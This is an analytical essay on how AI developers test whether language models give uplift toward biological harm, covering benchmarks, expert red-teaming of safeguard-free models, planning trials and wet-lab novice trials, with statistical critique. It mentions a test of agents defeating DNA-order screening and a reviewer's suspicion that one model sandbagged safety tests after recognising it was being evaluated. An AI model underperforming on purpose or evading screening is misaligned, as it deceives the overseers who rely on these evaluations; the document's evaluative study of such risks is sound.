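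In EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent a new computational method for a prediction problem, such as estimating how stable a protein is. OpenAI checks how accurately the method predicts results the model has not seen and grades its novelty separately. A single score would not distinguish an accurate copy of a known method from an original one that does not work. OpenAI says it tests this because scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. It labels both Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench exploratory.

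BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI released on 6 November, tests more ordinary laboratory work. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reported that OpenAI built its 100 tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The model has to interpret raw data such as microscope images, photographs of bacterial colonies and instrument readings. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that other benchmarks rely on charts and images that scientists chose for their papers, which may leave out the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though models still fell short in some areas. OpenAI designed the test to measure usefulness to scientists, but it also bears on risk because a beginner who cannot tell whether an experiment worked needs this kind of help.

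### Long tasks for agents

An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Biological design software normally takes expertise to run. RAND has tested agents on this software because they might let people without that expertise use it.

SecureBio's ReproBAIT gives an agent scientific papers about a biological AI tool and asks it to rebuild the tool. The score compares the agent's version with published results, so it can exceed 100 percent. The railfree GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9 and 106.6 percent, depending on the task. Another SecureBio test measures whether an agent can defeat the screening DNA suppliers apply to orders. The railfree model scored 69.8 percent on that test, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8 percent. High scores on these two tests show that a model can do difficult computer work without supervision.

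To approximate laboratory work more closely, Sequitur Research tested GPT-6.2 Astra in a simulation. The model had to plan and run what would be several weeks of work on three harmless organisms, including operating instruments and recovering from mistakes, with no guidance once it had started. But the simulated facility was advanced and well resourced, and few people with bad intentions could expect access to one like it. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no threshold yet for a concerning result.

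Choosing the next experiment seems to be harder for agents than carrying out instructions. The company Gamow Labs built a benchmark called LabBench, unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. The agent sees the records that existed at the time and must commit to a next step. Graders check its choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, report that GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent, each give or take about seven or eight points.

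The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed, which suggests that they failed to identify what mattered among many records. A question set would not reveal this weakness, because whoever writes a question has already decided what matters. However, LabBench is flawed because it rewards agreement with the laboratory's choice, which may not have been the best one.

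OpenAI has also been building tests of judgement. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) presents one in which the model has to decide whether a pattern in messy data is biology or noise. Another, LifeSciBench, has 750 tasks written by working scientists. Liu, Ho and colleagues argue in *LifeSciBench* that most biology benchmarks ask narrow questions of pure knowledge, while real research is often ambiguous. OpenAI's card gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 a score of 63.4 percent on LifeSciBench, but Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces Benchmarks for AI Life Sciences Research* reported in the same month that the company's best model failed 63.9 percent of the test. The two figures probably use different scoring rules, such as partial credit in one and full marks only in the other, so anyone comparing models across documents has to check how each score was calculated.

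### When models pass the experts

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better. The highest achievable score is often below 100 percent, because some questions have wrong or disputed answers in the answer key.

The preprint behind *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* followed 27 models across eight benchmarks and found several of them close to saturation, including WMDP's biology questions. To compare tests of different difficulty, it used the formula

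(model's accuracy − experts' accuracy) / (1 − experts' accuracy)

which gives 0 for a model that equals the experts and 1 for a perfect score. On the VCT, o3's 43.8 percent works out at 0.28, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 percent at about 0.50. So the VCT is not saturated. It still has room to show that one model is better than another.

However, the VCT stopped being useful as evidence of safety much earlier. A low score is reassuring because a model that scores far below virologists on written troubleshooting probably can't do much to help a beginner with a virology problem. Once a model outscores the experts, the company can no longer make that argument, and a further rise from 44 to 61 percent neither restores it nor proves that the model is dangerous. Ho and Berg similarly describe poor results as a good sign and good results as highly ambiguous. Anthropic's term for the same problem is the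 "zone of ambiguity".

Even low scores are less reassuring than they used to be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads OpenAI's results as showing a slight fall on the tests for the High threshold and a small net gain on those for Critical. He worries that the model might be sandbagging (scoring low on purpose), because it showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. There is no direct evidence that it sandbagged on the biology tests. In SecureBio's tests, the model scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on three question sets and lower on two others. Evaluators also disagree about how much computation a model should be allowed before a low score counts as evidence.

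In June 2025 companies still relied heavily on question sets. By Ho and Berg's count, automatically marked closed questions made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic was the most thorough, with ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, against four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing on whether they tested for biological risk.

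OpenAI's mix of tests has since changed. Four of the six biology and chemistry tests in its June 2026 card were question sets, and only two of those were closed questions of the kind that Ho and Berg counted. By October, four of the eight tests were question sets. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates the tests for High from those for Critical, which makes sense because question sets can provide little more evidence about High. But OpenAI has kept all four question sets, with good reason, because a company that drops an old test can no longer use it to compare a new model with earlier ones.

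### From a score to a risk

Turner's 2026 preprint reviews hundreds of papers to examine what these evaluations measure and how close that comes to an estimate of real-world risk. They fall far short of one because a benchmark bears on only one of the three factors in expected harm, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and only on the part of that chance that depends on good information.

Even that part is hard to judge from a score because, as OpenAI reasoned about its protein test, biological work has many steps and errors compound. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 90 percent of the time. The same ten-point improvement per step could therefore be irrelevant at one level of ability and decisive at another. No benchmark shows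 what the success rate per step would be in a real attempt, and a single step that the model cannot help with could hold back the whole project.

Sceptics think there are such steps. Ho and Berg set out two of their objections. The first is that some manual skills come only from practice, so no written test can measure them. The second is that the work requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought existing tests barely covered either. They gave the first objection less weight than some sceptics do, because virologists who discuss these risks don't treat manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles. They also noted that many people already have access to laboratories.

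SecureBio has taken at least one of its computer tests into a real laboratory. Its paper *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes giving an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, control of a standard laboratory robot, while a human assistant supplied instructions and live photographs. A SecureBio researcher's talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, cites such work as confirmation that the abilities measured by computer tests carry over to the real world. That is fair for the tasks tested, but a robot that follows code removes the need for manual skill, and a beginner working at home would not have such a robot.

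I find a second answer more persuasive when it comes from the bench itself.

A reanalysis of a 2025 trial with beginners found that the models of the time often gave them wrong advice, so a lack of hand skills was not their only obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) adds that the advice has since become more accurate. If wrong advice helped hold beginners back, then testing whether a model gives correct advice is relevant to how much it could help them.

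Benchmarks are also the only evaluations that allow easy comparison across companies and over time. SecureBio tests models from nine companies under identical settings and publishes the scores on a dashboard. A company's trial with volunteers usually covers only its own model, so there is no way to tell how a rival's would have performed.

These replies justify using benchmarks to warn of possible risk, a more modest use than estimating it. Ho and Berg accepted the replies for this purpose. They found no strong evidence in the 2025 tests that a model could enable an amateur to develop a biological weapon. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out that possibility.

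## Expert red-teaming and planning trials with people

Benchmarks measure what a model can do by itself, but most capability thresholds describe what a person could do with a model's help. Developers therefore also test models with people, and two of their methods need only a computer. In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge how much it adds to what they know or could look up. A planning trial is an uplift trial in which people write plans and graders score them. Anthropic has come to depend on these exercises as the question sets have become too easy for its models. MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, found that the decision was based mostly on red-teaming.

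### How specialists rate a model

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days in long conversations with the ordinary model and a version without guardrails. Anthropic asked them for a detailed report, with no pass mark, on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully raise the risk. The specialists saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. A report like this can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but it is much less useful for comparing one model with the next.

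Anthropic has since added numerical ratings. In early 2026, more than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, worked through catastrophic scenarios with Mythos Preview and rated it on two scales. The uplift scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights that few experts anywhere could offer). A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The other scale rates the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3.

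Anthropic treats a median uplift rating of 2 as a meaningful signal of CB-1 ability. For CB-2, it requires a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three. Mythos Preview's median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

The ratings for Mythos 5.1, a later model, were about the same. The biologists' median was again 2, and those who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model the same or lower. Of the three chemistry experts, two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0. Some of that gap presumably comes from differences in what the raters already knew, since a person who already knows the answer gets little from a model that supplies it. Raters may also overrate a model on subjects they know less well. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview found that it helped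 most where they knew least, and one cautioned that people are bad at spotting mistakes outside their own field.

A bigger problem with using these ratings for CB-1 is that CB-1 concerns people with a basic technical background, while a rating of 2 from an expert shows that the model saves an expert time. Anthropic reasons that a model must be able to give the kind of guidance a typical expert could give before it can have CB-1 ability. That seems right, but it makes the rating necessary, not sufficient. In red-teaming, Mythos 5.1 gave figures that were really guesses and made errors of scale by a factor of ten or more. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward, so an answer that saves a virologist time could still mislead a beginner.

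Feasibility ratings are even harder to interpret, because the expert supplies part of the plan. Anthropic gives more weight to the uplift rating because it accepts that experts can reach credible plans without a model. But red-teaming has no control group, so the uplift rating depends on each expert's guess about how far they would have got alone.

One exercise with Mythos 5.1 gives a rough idea of how much the experts contribute. Anthropic gave a similar task and similar instructions to its STEM Fellows, whom it counted as non-experts. The experts' scenarios were judged largely feasible, while the Fellows' plans were only marginally feasible and had significant gaps. The Fellows also found that they needed their own scientific knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers.

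### OpenAI's closed pilot

In November 2026, OpenAI tried a different kind of red-teaming on GPT-6.2 Astra, inviting two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive, non-public information about existing and novel threats out of a railfree version of the model. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge who is looking for a dangerous idea. According to the passage of the system card that Turner quotes, they found that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and had trouble combining known concepts into anything new.

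This is decent evidence that the model does not give dangerous new ideas to people who don't know what to ask for. It is weaker evidence about the Critical threshold, which partly concerns help to experts. An expert would not stop at minimal prompts, so the pilot, by design, draws out less of the model's ability than an expert could.

OpenAI released the verdict but kept the findings within the testing group, on the grounds that publishing them could draw attention to harmful insights. This is a serious reason, because a published idea can't be withdrawn, and even a list of the topics on which a model did well would show people where to look. The reason is somewhat weaker for a negative result, since there is less to hide if the model produced nothing novel, although the experts' own questions might be sensitive.

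When a company withholds the details of a red-teaming exercise, outsiders cannot tell a thorough search from a brief one. A report that two experts tried and failed could describe an afternoon's work or a month's. Most of the details readers would need to tell the difference are harmless to publish: the hours spent, the number of attempts, whether the two experts agreed, and what result would have worried them. Anthropic, for example, publishes its rating scales, its benchmarks and a chart with a dot for each expert's rating, but says little about the scenarios themselves. Such disclosures don't let outsiders judge whether the experts' ratings were correct, because that requires someone with clearance to see the transcripts.

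### The trial that preceded ASL-3

A control group lets developers measure what people can do without a model's help. In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic hired the participants as contractors through SepalAI and Mercor. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

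| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Every participant's plan contained critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to make the plan fail. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53 after Deloitte updated the rubric.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, which Anthropic judged too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was the correct reading of so small a trial, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio includes 2.8 whether the ± figures are standard deviations (about 1.7 to 3.7, if each group had nine people) or already 95 percent margins on the averages (about 1.4 to 4.4).

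A trial of this size can still show that a large effect exists. The 38-point gap between the Opus 4 group and the control group is too big to be explained by luck on either reading. Sonnet 4's 17-point gap is clear on the first reading and borderline on the second. But nine people per group are too few to measure the effect precisely, or to show how it varies between, say, people with and without laboratory experience. Groups this small are also likely to miss rare successes. If one participant in twenty could write a sound plan with the model's help, a group of nine would contain no such person 63 percent of the time.

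The upper threshold had a separate flaw that more participants would not have fixed. Because the control group scored 25 percent, even a group with perfect plans would have reached a ratio of only 4, too low to meet the threshold. Anthropic's alternative condition, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it meant a difference in scores, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. On that reading, the trial could have reassured Anthropic, but no result could have shown that Opus 4 exceeded the upper threshold.

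Anthropic said text-based trials were much weaker proxies for the real world than was assumed when the threshold was set, because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It kept a similar threshold anyway, to be cautious. Contractors with two days and no stake in the outcome are also poor stand-ins for a determined person with months to work. The trials could therefore understate or overstate how much the model helps, since a determined person would get more out of both the model and the internet.

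Deloitte's staff both graded the trial and red-teamed the same model. The two results agreed, but they are not fully independent, because any mistaken belief at Deloitte about which steps matter most could have affected both.

### Protocols, scenarios and critical failures

By 2026 Anthropic was recruiting biologists with PhDs instead of general contractors. In a trial for Mythos Preview, participants with no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

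| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Days to finish | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than an internet-only control group of six. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the average had fallen below 1.8.

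Counting failures is better than giving an overall percentage, since a plan can score well on a rubric and still be worthless. But the count isn't a success rate, because a protocol with two fatal errors fails just as one with ten does, although a user who discovers that something is wrong has much less to fix. If all 18 failures were independent and equally likely, which is unrealistic, people who average 4.3 of them would write a flawless protocol less than 1 percent of the time, and people at Anthropic's benchmark of 1.8 would do so about 15 percent of the time. Under these assumptions, the benchmark is near the point where flawless protocols are no longer rare accidents, so it is a sensible level at which to raise an alarm.

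The comparison between models is less reliable. Participants with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had three days instead of four, or perhaps by chance. If chance or scheduling can raise the average by a whole error, either could also explain part of the improvement from 6.6 to 4.3. The earlier trial, with 10 people using Opus 4.5 and 11 in its control group, is probably also the source of that model's near-miss ratio of 1.97.

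In a third exercise, which required more original work, ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to construct a catastrophic scenario. Several outside experts graded the reports independently. Because all ten biologists used the model, the graders had to estimate how much it had contributed. No plan met Anthropic's standard for a notable result. A single plan would have been enough if graders had judged it both credibly executable and substantially improved by the model, and if it had stood out from what earlier models had produced.

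One capable person is enough to do harm, so looking for one exceptional plan suits the threat better than measuring the average. This approach also requires many participants, because even if ten attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

The graders noticed that Mythos Preview would elaborate on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. This matters a lot for uplift to non-specialists, who are most likely to start with such an idea. Mythos 5.1 seems somewhat better, because the Fellows reported that it pushed back on weak ideas. Other reviewers still found it too optimistic until someone challenged it.

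### Can a generalist with a model replace a specialist?

Since May 2026, CB-2 has depended on whether a model can substitute for scarce specialists, which neither expert ratings nor score ratios measure directly. Anthropic called its June decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. For Mythos 5.1, it used a harmless task that tested this substitution more directly.

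The company ran the exercise with Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist pairs scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

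Although that sounds close to what CB-2 describes, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the specialists in this trial were not among the few world leaders the policy refers to, and because CB-2 covers the whole path from design to use. The specialists also noticed a technical trade-off that the model had missed. But five teams provide very weak evidence for any conclusion about substitution. Even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, that would happen by chance one time in ten. Every team had the model, so nobody knows how far behind the generalists would have been without it, though seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task at all without it.

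A large advantage of this design is that a defensive task is much safer to describe in public. Anthropic could disclose what the teams had to do and where the specialists did better, which it could not have done with a weapons scenario.

The November exercise for Mythos 5.2 was bigger, with 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 in one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best report overall came from a team of phage experts.

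Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders were in effect estimating that the model made people about seven times faster. A trial with a control group could have measured the speedup. The low feasibility scores are better evidence that something is missing. Anthropic attributes them to the model's poor judgement, saying that it overestimates how novel an idea is and misjudges which technical details matter. But the teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which could have lowered their results regardless of the model's ability in biology.

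Anthropic has now relied on its models' poor judgement in several decisions in a row. In September it put Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly because the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that level. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but wants to know what score would have reversed it, and he doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump. This seems right. A feasibility score of 3 is low, but nobody outside the company can say whether the threshold is 5 or 8, and people may find a way to work around the model's poor judgement after the trial is over.

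### Novices on computer-based tasks

The broadest trial of beginners on paper and screen came from outside the model developers. Researchers from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere gave novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. As Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported in 2026, those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. ("In silico" means done on a computer.)

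The study is persuasive because even at the lower end of that interval, the models more than doubled novices' accuracy, and the result spans several models and many tasks instead of one plan. The ratio alone does not show how good the novices became, but four of the task sets also had scores from experts who had used only the internet, and the novices with models beat them on three.

These are computer tasks, and a trial of beginners in a physical laboratory is a different and harder test. Still, the study weakens the idea that beginners can't use a model's knowledge because they don't know what to ask. In the study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse. This figure is self-reported, and such information is often harmless, so it does not mean that safeguards failed nine times out of ten on dangerous requests.

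Surprisingly, models working alone often outscored novices who had their help. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that people were not using the models' full capabilities. Anthropic's protocol trial fits the pattern, since the agent averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the 4.3 averaged by biologists using the same model. In both cases the person added little or nothing on average. A trial with inexperienced users may therefore understate how much the same model would help them after a few months of practice, or after the software around it improves.

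### Proposals for a common standard

These trials used different participants, time limits, rubrics and cutoffs, so comparing their ratios can't show which model is most dangerous. Two proposals from 2026 try to fix this but disagree about which kind of mistake matters most.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, proposes that every study define in advance who counts as a non-expert, which parts of an attack the plans must cover, and how large an improvement counts as "material". For biology, a non-expert has passed at least one college course in a relevant subject but has not completed a degree in the field. One group plans without the model, one plans with it, and a third plans without it on the first day and revises with it on the second. This design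 separates the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one.

They tried the scheme on an unreleased model with 527 participants across the four CBRN fields, 139 of them in biology, and 67 expert graders. At least four experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. In biology, 49 people started with the model and 90 had none, which makes the margin of error for the comparison about 2.7 times smaller than with nine people in each group. The model gave material uplift only in the radiological field, and the uplift was smallest in biology.

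The biology result shows the value of control groups. Graders thought that 19 percent of the biology plans written or revised with the model contained expert-level instruction, nearly twice the study's 10 percent cutoff for that measure. This would have looked alarming on its own, but it was not a material improvement over the result for people who had only the internet.

But an improvement counts as "material" only if at least one measure rises by a tenth of its range and the rise is statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. With 30 comparisons, for example, that correction lowers the required p-value from 0.05 to about 0.0017. The improvement must also appear both when people write plans from scratch and when they revise them, although someone who wants to cause harm needs only one of the two. So in biology this model did not meet a strict standard, but it may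 still have given some help. This result doesn't contradict the large effects in Anthropic's trial or in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which tested different models with different people and tasks.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues at MIT (2026) argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so researchers should report results both with and without the strict correction. They say a trial should be large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. By a standard approximation, a trial with nine people per group has that chance only if the gap between groups is at least about 1.7 standard deviations. A gap of half a standard deviation needs about 100 people per group. The researchers also argue that a company that wants to claim its model is safe should have to show that the effect lies within limits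 it set beforehand.

Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument when the decision is about safeguards. A false alarm means that some biologists run into filters they don't need, which is a real but reversible drawback. Vaccaro and colleagues also propose registering trial plans securely with government AI safety institutes. This would ease the secrecy problem, since reviewers could check an unpublished design before anyone knew the result. Gupta and colleagues have the better procedure for recruiting and grading, and they have shown that it works at scale. A company could combine Gupta and colleagues' recruitment rules and blind graders with a more cautious decision rule.

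Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to measure the ratio of scores with and without the model, but this measure needs more care than they give it. Their example of an effect worth detecting is a ratio of 5, which is impossible whenever the control group scores above 20 percent, as it did in Anthropic's trial. They also treat an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny, but with a control group of nine, an infinite ratio will often occur by chance. Reporting both averages alongside the ratio would avoid most of these problems.

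Because trials with people are too slow to repeat for every release, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a regression:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from past trials. A company would put a new model's scores into the formula and run a full trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift exceeded a preset threshold.

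Forecasting uplift from benchmark scores is difficult because there have been few past trials. Each model in each trial supplies one data point, and the points are comparable only if the task and rubric stay the same. Anthropic's 2025 planning trial supplies three (1.53, 1.70 and 2.53). A formula with three adjustable weights can generally fit three points perfectly even if the benchmarks have no connection with uplift. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters, and a saturated benchmark stops rising while uplift may continue to grow. The forecast would be least reliable for a model much stronger than any in the data, which is when it is most needed. Vaccaro and colleagues limit the method to minor new versions, and for those it could be useful once there are a few dozen comparable results.

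Testing the model alone on the same task may be a quicker substitute for repeating a full trial. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every study also record this score, as Anthropic did with its five agent runs. The test needs no volunteers, and a company could repeat it for each new version. The score would not predict how a particular beginner will do, because beginners ignore good advice and fail to catch bad advice. But where models alone have matched or beaten the people using them, a jump in the score would be a good reason to recruit people and run the full trial again.

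## Laboratory trials of whether AI helps beginners

Testing whether a beginner can carry out a plan requires a wet lab, because graders can judge only whether the plan looks workable. The two best-documented public trials are a 10-person pilot by Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which used OpenAI's models, and an eight-week trial with 153 people by the non-profit Active Site. Neither found that a model made a statistically significant difference to how many people completed the whole task. The pilot was far too small to detect such a difference, and the larger trial ruled out less than its headline result suggests.

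### The Los Alamos pilot

OpenAI (2024) announced the study on 10 July and planned to have both experts and novices perform and troubleshoot standard laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o, a model that could process images and speech. The company's earlier trial had graded only written answers. In the laboratory, a beginner could show the model an unfamiliar set-up through a camera instead of describing it.

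According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), OpenAI supplied the models and advice on how they work. The laboratory supplied the technical expertise, designed the experiment and paid for it from its own research funds.

The finished study was much narrower than the plan. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reported in December 2025 that the participants were 10 Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience, and that no experts took part. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also type questions to ChatGPT o1. Everyone had the same harmless task of getting bacteria to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task took about three days, and anyone who failed could try a second time.

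| Outcome | Internet only (5 people) | Internet and ChatGPT (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 | 3 |

The groups differ by one person on each of the last two measures. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour half the time. Even if all five people with ChatGPT had finished, compared with three without it, the result would not have been close to statistically significant (p = 0.22).

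The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small. They also helped participants who got stuck, so the figures do not show what people could have done alone. Most of the control group eventually finished the task, so it was too easy to leave much room for a model to help.

Voice and video were distracting. In early tests, volunteers complained that the model interrupted too often, and they generally used written instructions instead. The model's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. ChatGPT o1 seemed to fix this error, but reading its long answers slowed people down.

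The researchers concluded that uplift studies should focus on describing how people and models interact and stop testing statistically whether uplift occurred. Their observations revealed things that a success rate would have hidden. But watching five people get stuck can't show how often they would have got stuck without the model, and uplift is defined by that comparison. Their other proposal seems more useful. They suggest running a few large trials, finding where a model helps people, and turning those points into automated tests that researchers can repeat on every new model.

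In July 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote that the findings showed ways AI can raise novices' skills. The December paper says only that the results are consistent with uplift, though they are just as consistent with no uplift.

### How Active Site designed its trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a far more ambitious experiment, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory for hourly pay.

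The team randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The team blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries on search pages. Four people in that group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

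The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together they model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate. Participants received goals without instructions and could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was the share of participants who succeeded at all three "core" tasks, which were cell culture, cloning and virus production.

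The team took several precautions to keep its own expectations from influencing the result. It registered the design before the trial began and the statistical plan before learning who had been in which group. An independent statistician drew the groups at random. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together, so the scientists who assessed them did not know whose they were. After the trial ended, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original, because the materials it had supplied made the original one unrealistic. It still did not know who was in which group, so it couldn't have known which group the change would favour.

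The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up, funded the study along with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations.

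Companies that would benefit from a finding of low uplift helped to plan the trial and, through the Forum, to pay for it. Because the trial was blinded and registered, it is hard to see how they could have influenced the assessment or the analysis. But those precautions would not protect against a design that was likely to miss a real effect, for instance because the tasks were too hard. This did happen to some extent, but it seems to have been a mistake, because the team assumed when planning the trial that models would more than double the success rate.

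### Four successes against five

In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The ratio of the first rate to the second, called the risk ratio, is 0.79. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

The interval is this wide because its width depends mainly on the number of successes, and there were only nine. A standard approximation for the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

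√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

The terms 1/4 and 1/5, which come from the successes, make up nearly all of it. Multiplying 0.65 by 1.96 and undoing the logarithm gives a factor of about 3.6, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.79 ÷ 3.6 to 0.79 × 3.6, or about 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a more exact method and got slightly narrower limits. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would have been roughly 0.53 to 1.18, and the trial would have ruled out a doubling.

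If 66 of every 1,000 beginners would succeed with the internet alone, the trial's results are compatible with models lowering that number to about 16 or raising it to about 170. Two more successes in the group with models would have moved the ratio of success rates from 0.79 to 1.18. These figures don't show that models hold beginners back or that they fail to help.

The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. With about 75 people per group, it would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. At the control group's actual success rate, the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success was only about 36 percent, and the chance of detecting a tripling was 73 percent.

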